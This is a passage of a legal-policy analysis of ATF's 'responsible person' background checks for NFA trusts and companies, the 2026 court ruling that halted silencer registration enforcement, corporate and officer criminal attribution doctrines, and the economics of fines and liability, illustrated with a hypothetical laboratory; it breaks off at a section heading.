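In December 2009 a trade group, the National Firearms Act Trade and Collectors Association, petitioned ATF for a stricter rule. It wanted ATF to collect photographs and fingerprints from the individuals who direct the management and policies of any trust or company that applies for NFA weapons. According to ATF (2016), the association was concerned that people legally barred from having guns could set up a trust or company and get these weapons without a background check.

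The association also wanted ATF to abolish the police certificate that individual applicants needed. It reported that some police chiefs feared their signature would link them to any later misuse of the weapon. ATF agreed that it already checked for itself whether state or local law forbade the purchase, so the certificate may have added little.

Trusts did not need a certificate, so law-abiding buyers also had a reason to form them. In lawnews.tv's *41p is now 41f*, a lawyer describes frequent calls from young single men who wanted an NFA weapon and had no interest in estate planning. After hearing the fees, they often chose something cheaper online. This is one lawyer's impression, but it suggests that much of the growth in trust applications came from people avoiding paperwork rather than people with something to hide. ATF checked neither group, so it could not tell them apart.

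### What commenters objected to

In the proposal it published in September 2013, ATF accepted the association's request for fingerprints but not its request to abolish the certificate. Instead, every responsible person of a trust or company would have needed a certificate as well.

Most of the more than 9,500 comments opposed the whole proposal. Most commenters also objected specifically to the wider use of police certificates and to the definition of a responsible person. More than a dozen commenters supported the whole proposal, and some of them called the existing rules a loophole and the extra paperwork a small inconvenience.

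ATF gave way on the certificate and abolished it for everyone, including individuals, in the final rule. Under its proposal, a chief who refused to sign for one trustee could have held up the whole trust's application. Applicants and responsible persons now send a copy of their form to the local police chief, sheriff or prosecutor, who can contact ATF with any disqualifying information but does not have to approve anything. ATF expected the notices to cost $5.8 million a year, nearly all of it for trusts and legal entities, while individuals would save about $1.8 million a year compared with the old certificates.

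The objection to the proposed definition had some merit. The proposal would have covered any individual with the power to "receive, possess, ship, transport, deliver, transfer, or otherwise dispose of" a firearm for the entity, and listed beneficiaries and shareholders as examples. Read literally, that includes a warehouse worker who is allowed to ship a gun but has no say in whether the company buys one. The final rule defines a responsible person as an individual who has the power and authority to direct the entity's management and policies insofar as they pertain to firearms.

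The definition is somewhat broader for trusts. It includes anyone who has that kind of power and whom the trust document or state law allows to receive, possess or transfer a firearm for the trust. This is reasonable because a family trust seldom has employees, and its trustees usually both make the decisions and keep the gun.

ATF rejected the more basic objection that trusts and companies should stay exempt. Its stated goal was to apply the same identification and background checks to individuals, trusts and legal entities.

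### Who would count at Larkmoor

Suppose Larkmoor wants a machine gun to test body armour. (Congress has generally banned possessing machine guns made after 1986, so an ordinary company would presumably need an older one.) The sole owner is a responsible person even if she has never seen the gun, because she can change the company's firearms policy. The laboratory head is one too if he can decide when the company buys, lends or sells a gun, but probably not if he only chooses which armour to test.

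The technician who fires the gun every day is not a responsible person, because she follows a policy that others set. The purchasing clerk isn't one either. The select agent rules would treat the technician differently, since anyone with access to a listed toxin needs individual approval. Larkmoor could not list its AI agent as a responsible person, however much choice the agent had over what to buy, because a responsible person has to be an individual.

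Ownership matters less here than it does for select agents. Under the toxin rules, an investor with 60 percent of the shares would automatically need an FBI check. The firearms rule covers that investor only if the shares give them power over firearms policy, which they probably do if the investor can replace the board. Three partners with a third each could all be responsible persons, although none would meet the ownership test for toxins. The firearms definition also covers indirect power, so an owner could not escape it merely by putting a holding company in between.

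A test based on power is harder to verify than one based on shares. ATF can read a declaration of trust to find the trustees, but a company's articles of incorporation are unlikely to identify who decides about guns. ATF therefore depends heavily on the company to list the right people. Each extra name means more forms and another chance of a refusal, which gives a company some reason to keep the list short.

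The term "responsible person" is also a little misleading, because it describes someone's power rather than a job. Rule 41F does not create a post with daily duties, such as the Responsible Official has at a select agent laboratory. ATF did propose to widen the definition of "person" so that a trust or company would include each of its responsible persons, making them subject to the Act's penalties to the same extent as the entity.

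### The forms and the cost

Besides the photograph and fingerprints, each responsible person submits a questionnaire, Form 5320.23, with details such as home address, date of birth and country of citizenship. ATF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the questionnaire is separate from the main application because an entity cannot supply an individual's identifying details for a background check. The notice treats a married couple who register a weapon jointly as an entity.

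The trust or company also has to prove it exists. ATF's proposal called for complete, unredacted copies of documents such as the partnership agreement, the articles of incorporation or the declaration of trust. Someone could still create a trust just to buy one gun, but ATF would have the names of the people behind it.

ATF estimated that checks on about 231,658 responsible persons would cost $29.4 million a year, including its own processing costs, or roughly $127 per check. The estimate is rough because ATF took the number of applications from trusts and legal entities that it processed in 2014, which must have been 115,829, and assumed an average of two responsible persons for each. A collector whose trust applied five times in a year would have counted five times, so the number of different people was presumably smaller.

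Comparing a later count of responsible persons with 115,829 would also exaggerate growth, because that figure counts applications. The fair comparison is with 231,658. The number of applications does seem to have grown quickly, from 40,700 in 2012 to almost three times as many in 2014, although the first figure counts forms ATF received and the second counts forms it processed.

### What a check at application misses

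ATF checks the responsible persons of a trust or company when it applies for a weapon, and again only if it applies for another. Suppose two brothers set up a trust, pass the checks and buy a machine gun. A month later they add a cousin with a felony conviction as a trustee. The cousin would commit a crime by possessing the gun, but nobody has to tell ATF that he has joined.

In 2013, ATF said it was considering requiring new responsible persons to submit the questionnaire within 30 days of a change, and it asked for comments, but it did not adopt the idea. In its questions and answers on the final rule, ATF confirms that nobody has to send it any documents when a new responsible person joins after approval. If the change happens while an application is pending, the applicant must contact ATF's NFA branch for guidance.

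Someone who plans ahead can therefore still get around the check by staying out of the trust until after approval. This is harder than it was before 2016, because at least one other person has to pass the check and put their name on the application. That person may also be unwilling to lie to ATF or hand over the gun. The rule probably does more to stop a barred person acting alone than one with a willing friend or relative.

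Under the proposal, a trust or company that had been approved within the previous 24 months would not have to resend the documents proving its existence, such as a declaration of trust, if it certified that they had not changed. The proposal listed the questionnaires, photographs and fingerprints separately, so the certification option does not seem to have been meant as a two-year exemption from the background check. But ATF would have to rely on the buyer's word that the documents had not changed.

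The rule leaves another gap when an owner dies. It lets an executor keep the dead person's NFA weapons during probate without treating this as a transfer. ATF decided not to define responsible persons for estates because an estate is temporary and exists to dispose of someone's property, whereas people form trusts and companies for a specific purpose and can keep them going indefinitely. The distinction is sensible, since an estate is not a practical way to avoid a background check, but it means the executor can have a machine gun in the house for months without any NFA check.

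### Explosives and the employees who handle them

Federal explosives law also uses the term "responsible person", for someone with the power to direct a company's policies on explosive materials. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 added a check on employees without that power. Under section 843(h) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, an employer sends the government the names of its responsible persons and of the employees it will authorize to possess explosives at work, often called employee possessors. ATF checks whether each person is in a barred category, such as felons or fugitives. It tells the employer the result and issues a letter of clearance to each person who passes.

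If Larkmoor tested its armour with small explosive charges, ATF would check both the owner and the technician who sets them off. The clerk who orders the charges would need clearance only if the job included possessing them, for example by signing for a box and locking it away.

Explosives license holders also face stricter rules on personnel changes than gun trusts do. PolicyRisk's *ATF Wants Comments on Paperwork for Explosives Samples*, a digest of new federal rules, reports that a final rule implementing the Act, effective October 26, 2026, requires license holders to report key personnel changes. ATF's interim rules from 2003 already required such reports. A licensed company that appointed a director with a felony conviction would have to report the director's name, whereas a gun trust could add the same person without telling anyone.

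According to the same digest, license holders no longer need to verify who accepts deliveries for them. This loosens the check at delivery, where a thief would most want to intervene, though it may matter less if the seller knows the customer well.

The approach to explosives is probably stricter partly because they get used up. A quarry needs more every few weeks and employs people to handle them, so it has a license or permit that ATF can renew or revoke. Reporting a new manager is a natural condition of keeping that license or permit. An NFA approval covers one weapon, and ATF may never hear from the buyer again. Employees also pose a greater risk at a quarry than in a family trust, where the people who can open the safe are mostly the trustees.

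From November 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk, gun dealers can use the FBI's background check system to screen employees who handle weapons, but they do not have to.

### Proposals for lighter checks

In 2025 and 2026 ATF set out to reduce the paperwork that rule 41F had created. It started by moving the questionnaire to electronic filing, according to PolicyRisk's *NFA Firearm Questionnaire Gets Facelift* (2025). It also proposed relaxing the photograph and fingerprint requirements.

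In May 2026, ATF (2026) proposed ending the notice to local police, including the copy of each responsible person's questionnaire. This would remove what was left of the old certificate. The police have rarely had a formal say since 2016, but a sheriff may know things that are not in a national database, such as repeated calls to a house that never led to a conviction. How much would be lost depends on how often sheriffs read the notices and contact ATF. If nobody reads them, the notices are only a burden.

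Gun-control groups have opposed this general direction. In a joint comment on four related proposals, including one on joint registration by spouses, Everytown (2026), Brady and Giffords described an "alarming trend" in ATF's changes to the NFA requirements. ATF no longer requires an application for most NFA weapons, so much of this argument is now out of date.

### A tax law without a tax

The NFA is formally a tax law. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax, about $5,000 in today's money, on making or transferring the weapons it covered. The application and registry were meant to help collect the tax. In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to $0, starting on January 1, 2026, for silencers, short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and "any other weapons". OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026) explains that this last category covers unusual concealable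 guns, such as pen guns and umbrella guns. Congress kept the $200 tax on machine guns and on destructive devices, which include missiles and poison gas, and it kept the application requirements for all the weapons.

A group of gun owners, companies, associations and 15 states argued that these requirements were invalid without the tax. On August 5, 2026, Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and in 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the NFA under the power to tax. Hendrix reasoned that a tax has to raise at least some revenue. He concluded that because the silencer tax now raises none, the rules that helped to collect it have lost their constitutional basis.

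One of the government's two main replies was that the applications still helped it to collect a different tax, which businesses pay each year to make, import or deal in NFA weapons. Hendrix answered that this tax has its own registration system and that the applications contribute very little to it. In 2025 ATF refused 691 applications because of problems with the business tax, while buyers and sellers transferred nearly 2.2 million NFA weapons. He also accepted the plaintiffs' argument that, if a link this weak were enough, Congress could put a $1 tax on grocers and then demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted to own broccoli.

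The government also argued that Congress could have based the same rules on its power to regulate interstate commerce, which supports most other federal gun law. Hendrix held that a court cannot rescue a statute with a power that Congress never used in passing it. This is the more debatable part of the ruling, because he accepted that Congress does not have to name the power it relies on, and the appeals court above him had stated in 1994 that the NFA could rest on the commerce power. He treated that statement as a non-binding side remark. Another judge might well disagree, and similar cases are pending in Missouri and Kentucky.

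Hendrix does not discuss whether ATF should check the people behind a trust or company, or whether rule 41F defines them well. His objection applies equally to an individual buying a silencer in her own name. The plaintiffs had also argued that the requirements violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. In ruling on that claim, Hendrix might have addressed whether fingerprinting is too heavy a burden, but he left the claim undecided because the plaintiffs had agreed to drop it if they won on the tax argument.

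The provisions the judge blocked fit this reading. They include sections 479.62 and 479.84 of the regulations, which require an application, but not sections 479.63 and 479.85, which set out the identification that applicants and responsible persons must supply. The identification rules are of little use for a silencer if nobody has to apply for one, but they still apply to machine guns. On the judge's reasoning, Congress could presumably bring back the checks for silencers by restoring a tax that raised some money, or by passing the requirements again under the commerce power.

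### ATF stops enforcing the rules

The injunction protected only the plaintiffs, their members and customers buying from the companies involved. The Justice Department could have asked for a delay while it decided whether to appeal, but it missed the deadline, according to *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article on a website run by Everytown. On September 24 the department told Congress that it would not appeal.

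In an August letter, members of Congress urged the department not to appeal the ruling and to apply it nationwide through rulemaking (Office of Senator Daines, 2026). ATF applied it nationwide on October 9, but through an enforcement policy rather than a new regulation. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told Richer that treating everyone alike was fairer than a confusing patchwork of rules. The policy is simpler than a system in which a silencer's legal status depends on whether its owner belongs to the right association, but the department can withdraw it much more easily than a regulation.

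A company or trust that wants a machine gun or destructive device must still apply, pay the tax and submit its responsible persons for checks. ATF now treats registration of the untaxed weapons as voluntary. According to The Dispute Index's *Was ATF right to stop enforcing registration requirements for silencers* (2026), the Gun Control Act still applies to all these weapons, so licensed dealers must run their ordinary background checks. State laws also remain in force.

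When the buyer is an organization, an ordinary dealer's check does not replace the one in rule 41F, because the dealer checks the customer at the counter. If Larkmoor sends its clerk to collect a silencer, the check is presumably on the clerk, who has no say in what the company does with it. The owner and the laboratory head, whose fingerprints ATF would have wanted before October 9, need not appear. In a private sale there may be no check on anyone, because some states do not require one (Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”*). For these weapons, a barred person with a cooperative employee or trustee is therefore in much the same position as before 2016, except that ATF no longer even receives an application it might recognize.

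A company that skips registration also takes a legal risk. ATF warns, in guidance quoted in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), that enforcement could resume if Congress imposed a new tax, a court overturned the injunction or the department changed its position. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband, and federal law generally provides no way to register them late. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. If Larkmoor bought an unregistered silencer now and enforcement resumed in two years, the people at legal risk could include a technician who joined after the purchase and merely used the silencer.

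A separate statute also bars licensed dealers from selling short-barreled rifles and shotguns without specific authorization from the Attorney General, and the Texas ruling did not affect that statute.

The gun trade moved quickly after October 9. Silencer Central, a retailer, announced that day that it would soon ship silencers to 30,000 dealers so customers could buy one and take it home immediately. The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, wrote to the attorneys general of 15 states, asking them to stop enforcing state laws that depend on federal registration.

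## When one party's act counts as another's

ATF fingerprints Larkmoor's owner because she directs the company's policy on machine guns. If a technician later breaks the law with the gun, the owner's fingerprints help investigators find her, but they don't determine whether she or the company must answer for the technician's act. That depends on attribution, a rule under which one party's act counts as another's.

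An employee's act can count as the organization's, as when a company pays a fine for an order its clerk sent. An organization's act can count as an officer's, so that a president answers for what went wrong in a warehouse. Under a 2025 drug law, a scientist's act can also count as that of a colleague who holds the DEA registration. These rules have different conditions and very different penalties.

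### From the employee to the organization

Courts first used this kind of attribution to decide who pays compensation. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the victim can sue the employer under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). The employer can be liable even if it did nothing wrong, because the driver was doing its work.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) extended this idea to federal crime. In 1904 the railroad's traffic managers agreed to carry sugar from New York to a Detroit dealer for 18 cents per hundred pounds instead of the published 23 cents, to keep the dealer from switching to ships. The railroad collected the full rate and later paid back the difference, a rebate that the Elkins Act of 1903 prohibited as favoritism. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000,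 or $18,000 on each of six counts, and fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each count.

The railroad objected that the fine would fall on innocent stockholders, and that neither they nor the directors could have authorized a crime. The Court replied that a company can act only through its people and already had to pay damages for wrongs they committed in the course of their work. Making it criminally liable went "only a step farther". The Court also reasoned that laws against rebates had not worked while prosecutors could punish only individuals, because the companies kept the benefit.

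The doctrine requires the employee to be acting within the scope of employment and for the employer's benefit. The traffic managers met both conditions, since setting rates was their job and the rebates won business for the railroad. The scope of employment depends on the kind of task, not on whether the employer approved the crime. Otherwise companies would almost never be liable, because they seldom approve crimes. If Larkmoor's clerk orders a controlled sedative for an unregistered building to save the company time, the clerk probably meets both conditions. A technician who steals the sedative to sell it is not acting for Larkmoor's benefit, so the theft should not count as the company's.

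The Elkins Act expressly made an employee's act count as the railroad's, so the Court was upholding a rule that Congress had written. Congress put a similar clause in the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 but left it out of the 1938 replacement, and the Court explained in 1943 that the clause had become unnecessary. A purchase regime therefore doesn't need its own attribution clause for a company to be criminally liable.

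Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of Anglo-American criminal law. The Court does not really answer this objection, since its reasons concern enforcement and profit more than blame. The point about profit justifies taking back what the stockholders gained, but the railroad's fine on one count was almost twelve times the $1,524.99 rebate behind it. The rest of the fine needs another justification, such as deterrence.

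Respondeat superior is still the law, but prosecutors have considerable discretion over when to use it. According to *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, the Justice Department adopted a policy in March 2026 for all white-collar cases except antitrust. The department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The law firm Robins Kaplan advises that a company's credit for cooperating will depend more on whether it can quickly identify the people responsible and produce documents. A company that cannot tell who placed an order may therefore find it harder to avoid prosecution.

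### From the organization to the officer

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown he knew about the shipments. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it reasoned that only the company was the "person" who had broken the law, unless the company was a sham that Dotterweich was hiding behind.

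In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored a manager's conviction under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It held that when a company commits an offence of this kind, so does everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, and that they could be convicted without knowing they had done anything wrong. This could be hard on a manager, but the Court thought Congress had preferred to put the burden on people who could at least find out about the rules rather than on the public, which had no way to protect itself.

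The Court refused to define which employees have a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal, and that Congress must say clearly whom it wants to punish before a court convicts someone who neither took part in a crime nor knew of it. The objection has some force, because managers who want to obey the law need to know which parts of the business they may go to prison for.

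The U.S. Supreme Court made the test somewhat clearer in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings, gaps under the doors and a bale of lime Jello that rodents had chewed. The warehouse was cleaner by March 1972, but some food was still contaminated.

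Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the FDA wrote to him about Baltimore, he consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who told him the division's vice president was already dealing with it. The jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

The Court upheld the conviction and held that prosecutors must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not show that he took part in the violation or knew about it. The title of president is not enough by itself, though a president will usually have the authority.

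Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer answers for his own failure to act, not for the act of the employee who left a warehouse door open. The effect is still much the same as attributing the employee's act to him, because the only visible wrong may be what happened in the warehouse.

The doctrine does not require what is "objectively impossible", so a defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had that power. The Court acknowledged that a president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 stores, but it did not follow that he could do nothing about basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

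Justice Stewart, writing for three dissenters, accepted most of this but thought the jury had heard something much vaguer. The trial judge had told jurors to convict if Park had "a responsible relation to the situation", and had declined to define the phrase. Stewart thought this was circular because the judge was in effect telling jurors that Park was guilty if they concluded that he was. He wanted them to find at least negligence. In 1948 the Senate had voted to go further and require willfulness or gross negligence, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment. This gives the majority some support, because Congress had considered protecting careful officers but did not.

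The doctrine would not necessarily apply to Larkmoor's owner, because both cases involved a law that does not require awareness of wrongdoing. The biological weapons statute, for example, punishes someone who "knowingly" possesses an agent without a peaceful purpose, and her power over the laboratory would not prove that she knew what was in its freezer. The firearms definition of a responsible person somewhat resembles the Park test because both depend on power and authority. But ATF uses the definition to determine whom to check before a purchase, and meeting it does not make a person guilty of every later violation.

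Prosecutors are probably less likely now to charge conduct as mild as Park's. Reed Smith's *Clean Air Act charges highlight DOJ enforcement and self reporting risks* describes a 2026 case in which the defendants allegedly moved illegal burning to weekends and holidays after an inspector warned them. The firm sees knowing, concealed violations like these as a continuing priority for prosecutors, despite an executive order against overcriminalization. Prosecutors would have much less interest in a president who had trusted the wrong subordinate.

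### From a colleague to the registered researcher

Section 3(b) of the HALT Fentanyl Act lets an unregistered scientist work under a colleague's DEA registration and makes the registered scientist answer for the unregistered one, even if neither is the other's boss. In the notice to DEA, the registered scientist affirms that the unregistered scientist's acts will count as the registered scientist's own. Congress also required the unregistered scientist to be acting within the scope of his or her professional practice.

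DEA can refuse only for a reason that would also justify suspending or revoking a registration, such as a drug-related felony conviction. If it does nothing for 30 days, the colleague can start work.

Suppose a chemist at Larkmoor is registered to study ketamine, a Schedule III anesthetic, and names a biologist under section 3(b). The chemist's affirmation covers "any act" of the biologist's that involves a controlled substance. Read literally, this includes acts with a drug the chemist has never used. This example assumes that Larkmoor counts as a "research institution", which the Act does not define. If Larkmoor itself held the registration, the biologist would not need the chemist's help, because a registrant's employees are exempt.

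The clause also covers acts that benefit only the biologist. If he steals ketamine and sells it, the theft should not count as Larkmoor's crime, because he did not commit it for the company. He has also acted outside his professional practice, so he has presumably lost his own exemption. But DEA can still treat the theft as the chemist's when it decides whether to take away her registration. The clause is broader than respondeat superior in this respect.

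The clause has much narrower consequences. The biologist's acts count as the chemist's only "for purposes of any proceeding under section 304(a)", the section on suspending or revoking a registration. The clause does not make the chemist guilty of a crime, so prosecutors would still have to prove her own part in the theft to convict her over the ketamine, as they would have before the Act. It also doesn't mention fines or refusals to renew, although research registrations must be renewed every year. DEA might try to use the theft to refuse her renewal, but she could reply that her affirmation did not cover renewals.

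Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) and BrainFutures both summarize the affirmation as accepting responsibility for the colleague's conduct with the drug, and neither mentions that it applies only to the registration. A researcher who relied on either summary might refuse to sign for fear of prosecution.

The 30-day period is also hard to apply in practice, because it begins when DEA receives the notice and DEA has not explained where to send it. Under the Act's faster route into Schedule I research, a researcher who already has a Schedule I or II registration can start 30 days after sending the notice, and Congress told DEA to accept those notices electronically. Section 3(b) has neither provision. The chemist should therefore get proof of delivery, since the biologist has no exemption if he starts too early.

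### Should whoever could have prevented it answer for it?

The reasoning in Park suggests a more general argument for holding people responsible:

1. Someone in the organization had the power to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
2. A person who accepts that power, in a business that can harm the public, has a duty to use it.
3. If the violation happened anyway, that person failed in the duty.
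4. Someone who fails in such a duty should answer for the violation, even without having known about it.

It follows that whoever could have prevented the violation should answer for it. Each premise of this argument is weaker than it looks, although the argument is appealing for dangerous purchases because the laboratory's owner can check its freezer and a neighbour cannot.

#### An officer who delegated carefully

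Suppose Larkmoor's owner hires an experienced laboratory head, gives him written procedures for controlled drugs and pays an outside auditor to visit every year. Between two audits, the laboratory head starts keeping the sedative in an unregistered building.

The owner had so much power over him that the first premise is almost trivial, because an owner can always prevent a violation by closing the laboratory. For the premise to be useful, "power" has to mean what she could have done with reasonable effort while still running the business. The duty is easier to accept, since she chose to own a company that handles dangerous things and she receives the profits.

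The weakest premise here is that the violation shows she failed in her duty. Hiring good people and checking their work is a way of using her power, and even a good system will sometimes miss something. If she took reasonable care, it is hard to see what she should answer for.

Park is less harsh on this point than it first appears. The FDA's 1970 letter mattered because it had warned Park that his system was failing in Philadelphia, and most of the same people were in charge of sanitation in Baltimore. The Court also did not decide whether his testimony about delegation entitled him to a jury instruction about lack of power, because his lawyer had not asked for one. Larkmoor's owner could argue that she had received no such warning. But the Court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", and a prosecutor might persuade a jury that one audit a year was not enough. Stewart's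 negligence requirement would protect her better, and it seems fairer when a conviction can lead to prison.

#### A wrong that no single employee knew in full

Now suppose the clerk orders the sedative for the storeroom across the county line. The clerk knows the address but does not know that the drug is a controlled substance. The laboratory head knows the drug is controlled but assumes it will come to the laboratory. The officer who signed the DEA application knows which building is registered but never sees the orders.

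Any of them could have prevented the mistake by asking one question, but none had much reason to ask it. If being able to ask counts as power, the argument would make nearly everyone involved answer for the mistake, but if power requires knowing that something is wrong, nobody had it. The most promising candidate is whoever could have set up the ordering system to compare delivery addresses with the certificate. Park supports this, because the Court held that officers must put measures in place to ensure that violations do not happen. In a small company, however, the system may have developed over the years, and picking one person as its designer would be a little artificial.

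Holding the company responsible is more natural, because it divided the work this way and can change the arrangement. This is easy if the offence does not require knowledge. The clerk was doing their job for Larkmoor's benefit, so the order counts as Larkmoor's. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to combine what three people knew. The 1909 decision allows a court to attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but it doesn't settle whether a court can combine several employees' partial knowledge, since the railroad's traffic managers had arranged the rebates themselves and knew what they were doing.

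Current policy seems to discourage such cases. According to Robins Kaplan, June 2025 guidelines on foreign bribery direct prosecutors to focus on individuals' misconduct and not to attribute "nonspecific malfeasance" to corporate structures. The guidelines do not cover drug purchases, but the firm sees them as part of a wider emphasis on individuals. If prosecutors took the same approach here, quite possibly nobody would answer for Larkmoor's order.

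#### An employee who defied orders

In the last case, the clerk knows all the relevant facts and has been told in writing to send controlled drugs only to the laboratory. The clerk sends the sedative to the storeroom anyway, because the courier charges Larkmoor less to deliver there.

The company can't easily escape liability by pointing to its instructions. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1909 that an employer must pay civil damages even when the employee acted against express orders. The Court then based criminal liability on the same principle, but it did not have to decide whether a company is criminally liable when an employee disobeys orders, because nobody had told the traffic managers not to give rebates. If instructions automatically excused a company, any company could protect itself by sending a memo and ignoring what happened next. That is a good reason against an automatic excuse,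 though a weaker one if Larkmoor enforced its instructions.

The owner has a better defence than the company. She used her power when she gave the order, so if she also had the supplier lock the account to the laboratory's address, and the clerk got around this with a forged letter, she could fairly claim that she had been powerless to stop the clerk. If she had caught the clerk doing the same thing last year and changed nothing, she would be in much the same position as Park after his letter from the FDA.

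The registered chemist is worse off than the owner in one respect. If the biologist defies her instructions about ketamine, his act still counts as hers in a proceeding about her registration, and the clause has no exception for someone who had no power to stop him. The chemist may have had none, since the Act does not require her to supervise the biologist, who could even be her supervisor.

The argument from power therefore does not justify section 3(b). A better justification is that the chemist agreed in writing to answer for her colleague and risks losing her registration, not going to prison. If drugs are disappearing from a laboratory, DEA has a reason to suspend the registration whether or not the registrant is to blame. The chemist could still lose years of research because a colleague stole, so she would be wise not to sign for anyone whose work she cannot check. Congress may well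 have wanted researchers to be that cautious.

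## Who bears the penalty, and what it deters

If the registered chemist refuses to vouch for a careless colleague because she might lose her registration, the threat of the penalty has worked before anything has gone wrong. Lawmakers hope for the same effect when they threaten a company with a fine or a manager with prison. Whether the threat gives anyone enough reason to spend money or effort on safety depends partly on who would bear the penalty and how much they have to lose.

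### The case for penalizing the organization

The law would hardly need to penalize companies if it could make each wrongdoer pay for the full harm. But employees seldom have enough money for that, and an employer can often find the culprit more cheaply than the government can, as Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. Some employees also don't respond rationally to the threat of a penalty.

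A company that expects to pay for its employees' wrongs can screen new staff, tighten security, require a second signature on orders or stop paying bonuses that reward cutting corners. The government does not have to know which of these would help most at Larkmoor. If the penalty equals the harm, plus an increase to allow for undetected wrongs, Larkmoor has a reason to work it out itself. It will also have to charge more for its product, so customers will buy less of something that is dangerous to make.

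This argument assumes that the company can pay the penalty and can control its staff.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a $50,000 alarm system would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steals a pathogen from Larkmoor and causes $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000 (0.001 × $100 million), so the alarm is worth twice its price. But Larkmoor has only $2 million in assets, so that is the most a court could make it pay. Its expected loss is therefore only $2,000, and an owner who cared only about money would skip the alarm. Larkmoor would need $50 million in assets before the threat of a fine made the alarm worth buying.

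*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general version. A party chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause harm *L*, society is best off when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. A risk-neutral party whose assets *y* are less than *L* will minimize *x + p(x)y* instead. Shavell proves that when a party is liable even for accidents it took care to avoid, it takes less care the less it owns, and none if it owns little enough. It may also start a business that is too dangerous to be worth running.

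A fine on an individual has the same weakness. If the laboratory head has $300,000 in savings, the risk of losing it all adds an expected loss of $300. Fining both the head and the company brings the total expected loss to only $2,300.

Compulsory insurance might help if the insurer could check for the alarm. A fair premium for full cover would be $100,000 without the alarm, and a lower premium with it would give Larkmoor a good reason to install it. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same with or without the alarm, and Larkmoor would no longer have even its own $2 million at stake. Larkmoor is unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily, since 98 percent of the premium would pay for harm it could never have paid for itself. Lawmakers could instead require every laboratory to have large assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*,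 warns that such rules may keep out some parties who ought to be allowed in.

Losing a license is a more promising threat, mainly because officials need not wait for a disaster. If they revoked Larkmoor's certificate only after a theft, the 1 in 1,000 chance would still make the threat weak. But suppose the rules require an alarm, inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of noticing a missing alarm, and the certificate is worth $1 million to Larkmoor in future profits. The expected loss is then $100,000, more than the alarm costs. A $600,000 fine for the missing alarm would also work, because Larkmoor could pay it and the expected loss would be $60,000. The timing therefore matters more than the kind of penalty, though revoking a license also takes away profits the company has not yet earned.

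Prison does not depend on what anyone owns. The laboratory head would buy the alarm with Larkmoor's money, so even a small chance of prison might persuade her to ask for it. The owner might be harder to persuade because the $50,000 is in effect hers. If she would lose both the company's assets and her freedom after a theft, she would buy the alarm only if she thought prison was about as bad as losing $48 million. Some people would think so, but many take small risks with their freedom for much less. Prison is also expensive for society, as Shavell notes.

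### An employer with too little to threaten

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may have trouble making its employees careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, describe an employee whose work may cause a $500,000 accident. The chance is 4 percent if he is careless and 1 percent if he is careful, and being careful takes effort worth $2,000. Care reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so the effort is worthwhile.

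After an accident, the company can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises his chance of losing it by three percentage points, an expected loss of about $970. He is therefore better off being careless, even though his employer is liable for the whole $500,000. If the state can also fine him $100,000, the expected cost of carelessness rises to about $4,000, and he takes care.

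Polinsky and Shavell assume the state can collect more from an employee than an employer can. This is plausible because someone who faces jail for not paying a fine may borrow from relatives to pay it, whereas someone who loses a civil lawsuit usually lacks that incentive. They also find that the company gains when its employees face fines. It must pay higher wages to compensate for the risk, but its liability costs fall by much more. They would reduce the company's own liability to $400,000, so that its penalty and the employee's fine together equal the harm.

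A personal fine works here because the accidents are fairly common and the employee can afford a penalty large enough to deter them. The same fine would add only $100 to the expected cost of skipping Larkmoor's alarm. The fine might still persuade a technician to lock the freezer, which takes a few seconds.

Courts also make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell warn that careful employees who fear a wrongful penalty may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work altogether.

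### When finding misconduct costs more than ignoring it

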